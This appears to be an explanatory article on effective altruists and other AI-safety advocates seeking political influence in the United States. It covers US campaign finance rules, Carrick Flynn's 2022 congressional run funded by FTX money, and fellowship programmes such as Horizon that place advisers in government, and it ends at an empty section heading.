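# Effective altruists and political power: the case for and against seeking influence in government to reduce AI risk

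## Why advocates of AI safety turned to government

Since about 2022, people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence have sought influence in American government. Some have run for Congress, and others have given money to candidates, taken jobs as policy advisers, or helped state legislators write bills. Many of them are effective altruists, members of a movement that began among academics in Oxford and first became known for its work on global poverty. Effective altruists disagree about whether seeking political influence lowers or raises the risk from AI.

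### Effective altruism and AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and community whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, starts with how widely charities differ in what they achieve. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets in poor countries save a child's life for about $5,500. Effective altruists try to give a stranger abroad the same weight as a neighbour, so they see this difference as a strong reason to spend the money on bednets.

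They choose causes similarly, asking how large a problem is, whether effort can make headway on it, and how few people already work on it. AI risk stands out for its size and for how few people work on it. People might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or a tiny elite might use such systems to take power. Either could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. By the same introduction's count, only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human values. Hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, work on making the systems more powerful.

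The community's priorities changed over about a decade. Global health and poverty clearly led its first survey in 2015. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, AI risk came third among "top priority" answers, behind global poverty and climate change. By 2024 it had drawn level with global health at the top. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, from roughly 1,850 responses. People who described themselves as highly engaged in the community rated AI higher than others did. But respondents on average would still give the largest share of the movement's resources, about 37%, to helping people in the near term, so much of effective altruism is unrelated to AI.

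AI safety advocates are a different and looser group, made up of anyone who presses for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article, calls the two groups distinct but deeply entangled, since effective altruists supplied much of the early money and talent, and many leading figures in AI safety still share donors and speak at EA conferences. Other advocates came to the cause in different ways. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. He now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to the public. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, wants to ally the cause with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. Some who did come through effective altruism have since dropped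 the name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, opens with a lightly fictionalised local group that chose a neutral name and kept the same causes.

Opponents seldom distinguish effective altruists from other advocates of AI safety. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile account of a fight over a California bill, treats "Effective Altruists" and the AI safety movement as one group backed by billionaires. Advocates with no link to effective altruism may therefore be judged by its reputation, good or bad, when they enter politics.

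For years, most advocates of AI safety deliberately avoided public politics because they thought loud warnings would advertise the technology. They had some evidence for this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that warned of extinction risk, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many effective altruist readers, argues that the community "overlearned" this lesson and stayed quiet too long. The blog also attributes the late start to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. People tied to FTX led the first political efforts of the early 2020s, and its collapse destroyed what they had built and discredited later attempts.

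### The argument for influence

The basic case for seeking influence runs as follows.

1. The risk from advanced AI is large.
2. Companies in competition with one another will not restrain themselves enough.
3. Governments can bind all of the companies at once.
4. Few officials attend to the matter.
5. So one more attentive official has high expected value.

Premise 2 is about incentives more than character. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may not reduce the overall danger. Consistent with this logic, protesters outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses too. Premise 3 adds an authority that can make everyone keep such a promise.

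The conclusion depends on two concepts. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Counterfactual effect is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose a group spends $1 million on a candidate and so raises her chance of winning from 40% to 42%. The counterfactual effect on the election is those two points, because she might have won anyway. Suppose that in office she has one chance in a thousand of deciding whether a safety law passes, and that the law would cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a thousand. Then

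0.02 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00000002,

or one in 50 million. With eight billion people alive, that is 160 lives in expectation, at $6,250 each, which is close to GiveWell's figure for bednets.

The estimate is far larger for anyone who also counts future generations, and zero for anyone who thinks her rival would have voted for the same law. The calculation must also include bad outcomes. If the spending provokes opposition that is equally likely to sink another law of equal worth, the gain disappears, and slightly stronger opposition turns it into a loss. Nobody can measure these inputs well, and a tenfold error in any one of them changes the answer tenfold. People will weigh such a calculation differently, partly because of temperament. In the 2024 survey, Pedersen and Moss found that respondents on average somewhat agreed that they were comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact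 interventions, but were neutral about ignoring risk altogether.

Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Some reject premise 1 because they find the danger speculative; From the New World, for example, writes of effective altruism's "sci-fi logic". Others reject premise 2 because they expect voluntary commitments, reputation or fear of lawsuits to keep companies careful. Still others question premise 3 because they doubt what governments can do. One country's law does not reach another's developers, a clumsy rule may hinder safety work, and a federal law or rule can undo a state's success by displacing state laws on the same subject, which is called federal preemption.

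Premise 4 was probably truer in 2022 than it is now. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on net, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky in February 2026. McCoy expects Congress to act on AI one way or another. If he is right, an extra official adds less just by paying attention to AI, and the case for seeking influence has to depend on what that official would do differently.

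The remaining objections apply even if the first four premises are true, because they concern the step to the fifth. One is polarisation, in which a position becomes attached to one political party, so that winning one side's support means losing the other's. Another is that pursuing office and money corrupts people's judgement. A third is that a small, well-funded group has no democratic mandate to steer policy. This is close to what the researcher Richard Ngo calls structural power-seeking, which means acting in ways that tend to increase a group's power, whatever its motives.

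### Four routes to influence

Running for office brings more public scrutiny than any other route to political influence. Reporters and opponents examine a candidate's record and donors, and voters can reject the candidate or later vote the winner out. Running also demands the most from candidates, who give up months or years and may gain nothing. The winner gets a vote, a platform and the power to introduce bills.

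Funding someone else's campaign spreads the cost over many people. The law makes direct gifts public, but donors aren't accountable to voters, and they can't legally hold the politician to anything afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of how ordinary political committees operate, donors mostly get access, in that a legislator considering an obscure bill takes their call first and listens to them longest. A few groups also get compliance by threatening to fund an opponent.

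Advisers and legislative staff work almost entirely out of public view. Voters control them only indirectly, through the official who employs them and can ignore or dismiss them. A salary or fellowship stipend costs little compared with a campaign, and a knowledgeable aide in an office where nobody else follows AI may shape several decisions a year.

Lobbyists and people who draft bills from outside government work partly in public. A bill needs an elected sponsor, hearings and recorded votes, so the proposal is public even if few people know who first drafted it. The work takes specialists and time, and the opposing industry can usually pay for more of both. One route to influence can also help another, since a legislator who has sponsored a bill may later run for higher office and attract donors because of it.

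### What US law lets money do

A direct contribution is money that a donor gives to a candidate's own campaign. The Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists the individual maximum as $3,500 per election. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the primary and the general election count separately, so one person, however wealthy, may give a candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle.

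This makes a community of moderately prosperous people willing to act together unusually valuable. Astral Codex Ten calculates that a thousand effective altruists giving $7,000 each would raise $7 million, about as much of this money as any cause can gather. The large foundations that finance most AI safety work cannot substitute for them, because tax-deductible charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates.

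Two other kinds of organisation can take large sums. A super PAC is a committee that may raise unlimited amounts, including from corporations and unions, and spend them for or against candidates. It must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation is a non-profit that may lobby without limit and do some electoral work, usually without naming its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the public sees the non-profit's name, not the original donor's. Paid federal lobbyists above certain thresholds must register and report their clients and fees, but people who only advise a legislator's office on request often need not.

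A dollar given to a candidate's campaign also buys more television advertising than a dollar given to a super PAC. Broadcasters may charge candidates no more than their best commercial customer pays for a comparable spot. This rule applies for 45 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023), and federal regulations set the same periods for cable systems (eCFR). Super PACs pay market rates. Marketplace's *How much did that political ad cost?* (2023) found that both candidates for governor of Kentucky paid $400 for a 30-second spot during *Jeopardy* in Lexington, while a committee backing one of them paid $1,200. At those prices, a maximum donation of $7,000 buys 17 spots through the campaign and five through the committee.

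The gap was at least as wide in places in 2026. The Downballot's *Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big* reports that by the second week of September, super PACs in the Texas Senate race were paying more than twice the candidates' rate, and as much as five times according to one unnamed Democrat. Across nine close Senate contests, Republicans had accounted for 60% of the advertising money but only 54% of the advertisements by the end of September. Late booking and their reliance on outside groups explain part of the difference. Candidates do not get the discount on streaming or social media. TheWrap's *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* puts political advertising up to 28 October 2026 at $11.4 billion, of which broadcast and cable took about 61%.

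Parties gained a larger role during the same campaign. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political-Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits* notes that the ruling kept the limits on contributions and the ban on coordination by super PACs and 501(c) groups. In August the Federal Communications Commission's *Order on Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed a broadcasters' challenge to the agency's guidance that joint advertisements by a party and a candidate qualify for the candidate's rate. An individual may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, so a wealthy donor now has a second way to pay for cheap airtime. It suits single-issue donors poorly, because the party decides which candidates benefit.

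### The attempts since 2022

- 2022: Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist, runs for Congress in Oregon and loses the Democratic primary in May. FTX collapses in November.
- 2023: Fellowship programmes with money from EA donors have AI advisers at work in congressional offices and federal agencies.
- 2024: California state senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passes it and the governor vetoes it.
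- 2025: California enacts Wiener's narrower SB 53, and New York enacts the RAISE Act, which state legislator Alex Bores wrote. Investors and AI executives launch Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to such laws. Bores enters a race for Congress in October.
- 2026: Super PACs on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spend on Bores's primary and on the midterm elections of 3 November.

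## Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress

Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign in Oregon was the first large test of the case for seeking office. Flynn, an effective altruist running for office for the first time, was one of nine Democrats in the primary for the new 6th district, which Oregon gained after the 2020 census. The district includes Salem and reaches the edge of the Portland suburbs. Flynn finished a distant second, although outside groups had spent more than $13 million to help him.

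### The candidate and his platform

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a small Oregon town, where a flood once left his family homeless. According to the biography he submitted to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*, he attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship. He then went to Yale Law School, co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and joined the research faculty at Georgetown University. He also published on superintelligent AI with Nick Bostrom. He moved back to Oregon in 2020.

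Flynn listed pandemic prevention as his first priority and did not run on AI. The other priorities he gave Ballotpedia were manufacturing jobs, a working Congress, clean energy, abortion rights and equality. His supporters wanted him to push for a $65 billion plan to prevent future pandemics, which the Biden administration had proposed in September 2021 and Congress had left almost entirely unfunded. Few members seemed to oppose the plan, but none had made it their main cause. One supporter argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that even a chance below 1% of getting it passed would justify donating, because the plan might save trillions of dollars and millions of lives. Others make the same expected value argument about AI. Some donors also hoped that a committed effective altruist in Congress would help with existential risks in general.

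### Where the money came from

Some effective altruists gave to Flynn before any super PAC was involved. In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2022) estimated that individuals in the community gave about $900,000. He did not show how he reached the figure, but it is plausible. If he is right, effective altruists supplied nearly four fifths of the $1,147,786 that Flynn's campaign took in. At the time, a donor could give at most $5,800 across the primary and the general election, so $900,000 is equivalent to about 155 people giving the maximum.

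The much larger sum came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who was a billionaire at the time. He spent most of it through the committee profiled in FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). The committee formed in January 2022 to elect "champions for pandemic prevention". By the end of June it had raised $28 million, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. It was buying television and digital advertisements for Flynn by 22 February and had spent $5.8 million on him by 6 April, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022).

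Two more committees began supporting Flynn in April. House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership in the House, bought roughly $1 million of advertisements. Justice Unites Us, a new group that said it existed to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. After the vote, Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) showed that both were connected to Bankman-Fried. He had given House Majority PAC $6 million, and Protect Our Future was the only donor to Justice Unites Us. Because Justice Unites Us began spending in April, it did not have to name its donor until 20 May, three days after the primary. It then wrongly named a health care group that knew nothing of the donation. When the newspaper asked about this, Justice Unites Us called it a typo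 and corrected it.

Published totals for the race vary widely, mainly because reporters wrote at different dates. Adding ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022) to the other figures gives this:

| Spender | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future, against Andrea Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC, for Flynn | about $1,000,000 |
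| Justice Unites Us, for Flynn | $846,000 |
| **Outside spending on Flynn's side** | **about $13.2 million** |
| Flynn's own campaign (receipts) | $1,147,786 |
| **Total** | **about $14.4 million** |

Two years later, OPB (2024), Oregon's public broadcaster, put Protect Our Future's spending at "more than $7 million", which is therefore far too low. The figure matches the one OPB reported in April 2022, when three weeks of advertising were still to come.

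### The local reaction and the result

Few people in the district had heard of Flynn, and many wondered why Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, wanted him in Congress. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending that year. Flynn's campaign suggested that his work on disaster relief might explain Bankman-Fried's interest. That was close to the truth, but voters could not easily check it, and Flynn's rivals offered a simpler explanation, that Bankman-Fried wanted an ally for his industry.

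The intervention by House Majority PAC, which normally spends its money against Republicans, caused the most anger. Six of Flynn's rivals called it "unprecedented and inappropriate" in a joint statement, OPB (2022) reported, and Senator Jeff Merkley, who had endorsed nobody, called it "flat-out wrong". Critics also noted that about a fifth of the district's residents were Latino and that two Latinas were running, according to Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary* (2022). Bold PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, joined the protest and spent about $1 million on Salinas, though it might have backed her anyway. Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, told ClickOnDetroit (2022) that the campaign was grateful for the support and that its message was "clearly resonating".

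Rivals and reporters also looked into Flynn himself. He had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, partly because he had lived abroad for much of that time. Salinas had sat in the state legislature since 2017 and had worked as an aide in both houses of Congress. In the last week of the campaign, Protect Our Future began attacking her, spending $935,705 on television, radio and mail. It attacked no other Democrat in any of its races.

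Salinas won easily. The final count in Oregon's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* gives her 26,101 votes and Flynn 13,052 out of 70,979, or 36.8% to 18.4%. Supporters writing on election night put the result at about 38% to 19%, and those figures are still repeated. Salinas beat Flynn in all five counties of the district. Flynn's side had spent about $1,100 for each vote he received.

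### What a House seat would have cost

One supporter replied to the loss with a calculation. Bankman-Fried and others had spent $13 million on what the supporter took to be a 30% chance of winning the primary. If Flynn then had an 80% chance in the general election, the price of a seat was

$13 million ÷ (0.30 × 0.80) = $54 million,

which he rounded to $50 million. He thought people who cared about pandemics should pay that again, and noted that the spending might also make other politicians take up the cause in the hope of similar help.

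The calculation credits the money with the whole of Flynn's chance, but he already had about a million dollars of his own to spend in a crowded field. Only the counterfactual effect of the outside money should count. If *p* is his chance of winning the primary without it, the price of one additional seat is

$13 million ÷ ((0.30 − *p*) × 0.80).

Nobody knows *p*, but the answer depends heavily on it:

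| Assumed chance of winning the primary without the outside money | Cost of one additional seat |
|---|---|
| 0% | $54 million |
| 5% | $65 million |
| 10% | $81 million |
| 20% | $163 million |

Ten percent is a reasonable guess for one of nine candidates, and using it raises the price by half. The guess may be too high, because two other newcomers, Cody Reynolds and Matt West, won only 11.2% and 8.0% of the vote even though each raised more than Flynn's own campaign did.

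The other two inputs look optimistic. In November, two of the three forecasters whose ratings Ballotpedia lists called the general election a toss-up, and the third only leaned towards the Democrats. Salinas won by less than three points. With a 60% chance of winning the general election instead of 80%, the 10% row becomes $108 million. Flynn's defeat in the primary does not by itself refute the estimate that he had a 30% chance of winning it, but losing by two to one makes that estimate harder to believe. If the outside money angered as many voters as it persuaded, it did not improve his chances at all.

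Even a correct estimate would give only the cost of replacing Salinas with Flynn, and she may well have voted for the same pandemic bills. The estimates that donors made for Alex Bores four years later also need to subtract the candidate's chance of winning without the money and what the rival would do in office.

An individual donor, however, needed to know what one more dollar would do. When pressed for a number, Stein-Perlman guessed that in a race with this much money, an extra dollar might have a one in 500 million chance of changing the outcome. At that rate, the community's $900,000 raised Flynn's chances by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If $13 million had raised his chances from 10% to 30%, each dollar would have added one chance in 65 million on average. Both guesses can be right, because each additional dollar has less effect. One local Democrat recalled seeing three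 Flynn advertisements in a single hour of television, and another one can't have persuaded many people.

The timing of donations therefore matters a great deal. Early donors paid for staff and other things that a super PAC cannot legally provide. One of them gave after speaking to the campaign and finding it overstretched. He later wrote that he might not have donated had he known that Protect Our Future would spend millions. Another commenter said that the community's specialists in political data had recommended donating early in the race and later stopped recommending it. If so, the advice was sound, but it didn't reach everyone who kept giving.

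### What supporters and critics learned

The most optimistic post-mortem came from a supporter who had donated the maximum. He argued that Flynn had come second of nine despite handicaps that a future candidate could avoid, such as his thin voting record, clumsy answers and lack of allies in local politics. He recommended starting years earlier, ideally in local office. He guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and practised. He gave no evidence for these figures, which are hard to reconcile with the number of ambitious local politicians who do this and never reach Congress.

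He had better evidence on local experience. Protect Our Future also backed more established candidates, and several of them won. It spent about $1.9 million on Lucy McBath, for instance, who was already in Congress. Opponents also called these candidates tools of the crypto industry, but the charge did less damage to people with records of their own. The comparison suggests that money is a poor substitute for a record, but it is flawed because a committee that picks likely winners will see its candidates win whether or not its money helps.

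A Democratic organiser from the district was much harsher. Flynn had remained "an enigma" to voters despite the advertising, the organiser wrote, and nobody could tell the basis for his website's claim that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes. Anyone could have seen the weakness in the federal filings, which listed fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside Flynn's family, against more than 750 for Salinas. The organiser thought donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas. A reader replied by asking for evidence that lobbying works better than funding candidates, and nobody in the exchange had much.

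Others doubted that the campaign had taught people much. Supporters often defended the cost by its "value of information", meaning that future candidates would learn from the attempt. But one effective altruist found most of the published lessons in ten minutes by searching online for advice on running for Congress. Campaign staff presumably learned less obvious things, such as how many volunteers would turn up, but it is doubtful that this was worth millions of dollars, especially as nobody had designed the campaign to test anything.

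Academic research on primaries might have seemed to support the spending. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that candidates who raise the most money early usually win contested primaries, while money is a weaker predictor of who wins general elections. Early money keeps a candidate from dropping out and attracts the party's professional organisations. One effective altruist used Bonica's results to estimate that Flynn, with about 90% of the money on his side, should have had roughly an 85% chance of winning.

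But that reading counts super PAC spending as if Flynn had raised it. Bonica studied what candidates raise themselves, and on that measure Flynn was ordinary. He raised about a sixth of the campaigns' total, counting Salinas's fundraising only through the end of April, when she had raised $600,000. Bonica also warned that causation may run backwards, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win. Having hundreds of local donors is evidence that people in the district support a candidate, but having one enormous donor is not, so the correlation gave little reason to expect that Bankman-Fried's money would work.

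Supporters also criticised how the community had made its decision. Stein-Perlman thought the donations reasonable on balance, but complained that people had discussed how much good Flynn might do and hardly discussed whether a donation would help elect him. Forum users upvoted weak arguments for Flynn and downvoted sound doubts. As the vote approached, some supporters took a prediction market that gave Flynn and Salinas about 50% each as proof of a close race. The odds showed only that traders did not know who would win, which they could not have known with so little polling. Others replied that people were giving one defeat too much weight and that slowness would cripple future candidates. The episode is a small, early example of how politics might distort judgement, even in a community that prides itself on calibration.

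### The case against holding office at all

Most of these critics wanted to win next time. But one essay on the forum in the summer of 2022 argued that effective altruists should not try, and that putting members of the movement into office would be useless or harmful.

The author first considered the claim that one determined member could pass the pandemic plan. At the time, forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House, which would leave a new Democrat nearly powerless. If Democrats kept the House, the most likely obstacle was the filibuster in the Senate, where Flynn would have no vote. New members also achieve little. Of the 101 who entered the House in the last full Congress, only 14 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The Tea Party on the right and the Squad on the left had far more popular support than Flynn and had still failed to enact their central demands.

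The figure of 14 in 101 is weaker evidence than it looks. Members of every rank often pass their proposals as amendments or as part of larger bills under someone else's name, and the count leaves out both. It also lacks a comparison with senior members. Most importantly, a new member who keeps a safe seat eventually becomes a senior one. But the essay is persuasive against the argument Flynn's supporters had made, which relied on a particular bill in a particular Congress.

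Its second objection was that a movement that ran candidates would in practice become a faction of the Democratic Party, since only about 3% of effective altruists called themselves right-wing and nearly all lived where only a Democrat could win. A representative must vote on abortion, taxes and everything else, and would acquire a partisan record on matters that effective altruists had no shared view about. Republicans would become harder to recruit and to work with. Because the filibuster usually forces the parties to cooperate, losing the support of one could do more harm than a few seats would do good. Protect Our Future was already moving in this direction, since it spent only in Democratic primaries.

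The essay's third objection was that elections create opponents. Almost nobody in politics had a reason to dislike effective altruism in 2022, but anyone running against an effective altruist would have one. The optimistic post-mortem had noted that Flynn's rivals attacked his crypto money and hardly mentioned effective altruism, even though he was a vegan who had written about superintelligence, and it concluded that the label was harmless. The essay argued instead that crypto had been an easier target, which a later opponent might not have.

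For an alternative, the author turned to advice from the economist Robin Hanson, who compares politics to a tug-of-war. Policies can differ in thousands of ways, but political fights concentrate on very few of them. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single left–right dimension could explain about 85% of the variation in congressional votes. Someone who joins a team adds a little force to a rope that thousands are already pulling. Hanson advises pulling the rope sideways, by pushing for a change that neither team has a position on, because few people will bother to resist. Effective altruists had money, researchers and no enemies, so they were well placed to do this as advisers, lobbyists or congressional staff, but not as candidates, who have to pick a team to run.

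### How the argument has held up

As predicted, Republicans won the House in November 2022 and again in 2024, so Flynn would have spent his first four years in the minority. Later events also supported the advice to work through sitting members. In December 2022, before Flynn could have taken his seat, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a spending bill. The act, written by Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. It did not provide the $65 billion, and nobody can say whether a champion in the House would have got more, but it was the kind of low-profile, bipartisan law that the essay described.

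The essay was right to warn of opponents, and AI safety laws did meet serious opposition, but staying out of elections probably would not have prevented it. The investors and executives behind Leading the Future announced their super PAC in August 2025, two months before Bores entered his race. They opposed bills that ordinary elected officials had sponsored with help from outside advocates, much as the essay recommended. Its assumption that few would resist a sideways pull holds for pandemic prevention, from which no industry expects to lose much. But a law that binds the largest AI companies would cost them money, and they can afford to fight it. Advocates who stay out of elections may still avoid some personal attacks, but not opposition from these companies.

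The warning about parties remains mostly untested, because no one who campaigned as an effective altruist has since served in Congress long enough to build a voting record. Donors concerned with AI safety had heeded it by 2026, when they funded candidates of both parties. A reader of the essay pointed out that it covers only American politics, and that effective altruists in some other countries may have a much stronger case for seeking office.

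The essay did not object to individuals running for office. It argued against a movement recruiting and financing many candidates of its own, and the Flynn campaign is weak evidence even about that, because it was one race with an inexperienced candidate and an extraordinary donor. The campaign does give good reason to reject running an unknown candidate with unlimited advertising in an open primary.

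### The collapse of FTX and the problem of one donor

Shortly after the primary, Bankman-Fried said on a podcast that he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 elections. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterms. A year later, a federal jury in Manhattan convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

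Bankman-Fried never stood trial for breaking campaign finance law. Prosecutors dropped that charge because the Bahamas, which had extradited him, had not agreed to it. They made the donations part of the fraud case. Their August 2023 indictment alleged that he had used money stolen from customers to make more than $100 million in political contributions before the 2022 midterms. At the trial, an accounting professor testified that he had traced customers' deposits to political donations and other uses. Two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues admitted to campaign finance crimes. Singh pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and told the court that donations in his name had drawn on money from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Ryan Salame, an executive who donated mainly to Republicans, pleaded guilty to a similar charge.

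These records show that FTX executives disguised the source of political donations, and they are strong evidence that much of the money belonged to customers. The jury did not have to decide which donations came from stolen deposits, so we cannot tell from the verdict whether those deposits paid for any particular advertisement in Oregon. Flynn's rivals were right to ask about the donor, but they feared that he wanted favours for crypto when everyone should have been worried about whether the money was his.

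FTX's collapse weakened the argument that a movement can safely build its politics on one rich supporter. Bankman-Fried had been an attractive backer because he could commit millions within weeks and cared about the same causes. But his support had already hurt Flynn badly while FTX was thriving, because voters judged Flynn by a man they knew nothing about. After the collapse, the arrangement also harmed people who had never met either man. Future budgets vanished, FTX's new managers wrote to politicians and committees asking for donations back, and opponents of AI regulation gained an easy way to discredit anyone with links to effective altruism.

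Having more donors would solve only part of this problem. If each large donor has a 5% chance of being disgraced, a movement with one donor has a 5% chance of losing all its funding. With ten equal donors whose risks are independent, it will almost never lose everything, but the chance that at least one of them is disgraced rises to 40%. Even if the budget survives, one disgraced donor may damage the movement's reputation. To protect its reputation, a movement has to ask where money came from before spending it, though outsiders could not easily have found this out in 2022. It also has to keep each donor's share small enough that voters do not think the candidate is running because of him.

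## Placing advisers and fellows in government

The essay that told effective altruists to stay out of elections recommended that they advise officials instead, which some had already started doing. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted $2,869,940 for a 2022 fellowship to place specialists in AI and biotechnology in Washington. The fellowship grew into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Supporters of this route hope that a knowledgeable adviser can improve decisions for the price of a salary, without provoking organised opposition.

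### How a placement works

A placement begins with a donor, who pays a fellowship programme to recruit people and cover their salaries. The Horizon Institute for Public Service takes applicants at every stage of a career and asks for an interest in emerging technology but no experience of policy. Fellows in its 2027 cohort will get ten weeks of part-time remote training. Each fellow also has to find a host, with the programme's help. Open Philanthropy designed the original fellowship in much the same way, with placements of six or twelve months in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Horizon soon lengthened them to one or two years, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

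The host supervises the fellow and sets the work, but usually doesn't pay the fellow. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets government borrow people from universities and non-profits. When the fellowship ends, the host may offer the fellow a permanent job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

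Offices accept these fellows because they badly need them. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says that congressional aides come to him with no instructions except that their boss wants to do something on AI. Companies offer briefings to fill this knowledge gap, and they have far more money than any fellowship. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, though only part of that concerned AI.

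A fellow has less power than this demand might suggest. Victoria Houed, who spent a fellowship in the office of the Speaker of the House, said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that a member's seniority and committee matter more than whether the member has good ideas. A fellow who works for the member writing a major bill may affect its text, while excellent memos written for a backbencher may change nothing. Neither the donor nor the fellowship fully controls which office a fellow joins.

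### Horizon and the older fellowships

Washington had such programmes long before AI risk became a policy concern. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and thousands of people have passed through its fellowships. Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded TechCongress, copying a similar programme for doctors and nurses. Roll Call reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in its eleven years and that two-thirds of its graduates moved into public service or non-profits.

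The Horizon Institute for Public Service is younger than TechCongress and AAAS and is growing faster. Early in 2026 it advertised that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35, its largest cohort. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists in its 2026 cohort, less than half of Horizon's 35, although TechCongress places people only in Congress. Horizon also helps to finance both organizations, and Impala's profile of its grants, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

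Horizon differs from these programmes mainly in its subject and its donors. AAAS covers all of science and draws on many scientific societies, so no one funder has much to gain from where a geologist or a chemist ends up. Horizon concentrates on a few technologies that its first funder considers dangerous. Its grants, as Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* compiles them from tax filings, come mostly from four sources:

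| Funder | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation (Moskovitz and Tuna) | $11,837,990 | 2023 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 2022 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 2024 |
| Seven smaller funders | $859,741 | 2022–2024 |
| **Total** | **$30,074,910** | |

National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable mainly manage donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the manager and later recommends who should receive it, but the tax filing names only the manager. About 58% of the money in the table came this way. Some of it may be Moskovitz's too, since Open Philanthropy has made grants through Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Horizon describes its donors as numerous and politically varied, but outsiders cannot check that from the filings.

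The figures also provide a rough test of whether this route is cheap. Dividing $30 million by 80 fellows gives about $376,000 each. The true cost could be lower, because Horizon runs other programmes and may not have spent all the money, or higher, because the list omits 2025. At that price, the $14.4 million spent on Carrick Flynn's side would have paid for about 38 fellows, most of whom would probably have stayed in policy. Flynn lost his election.

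But it is hard to measure how much difference a fellowship makes. Someone who applies to Horizon already wants to work in policy and might have done so without the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the group to donors, relies partly on fellows' own statements that the programme influenced their decision. An office without a Horizon fellow might also have taken one from TechCongress instead.

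### Politico's investigation of Horizon

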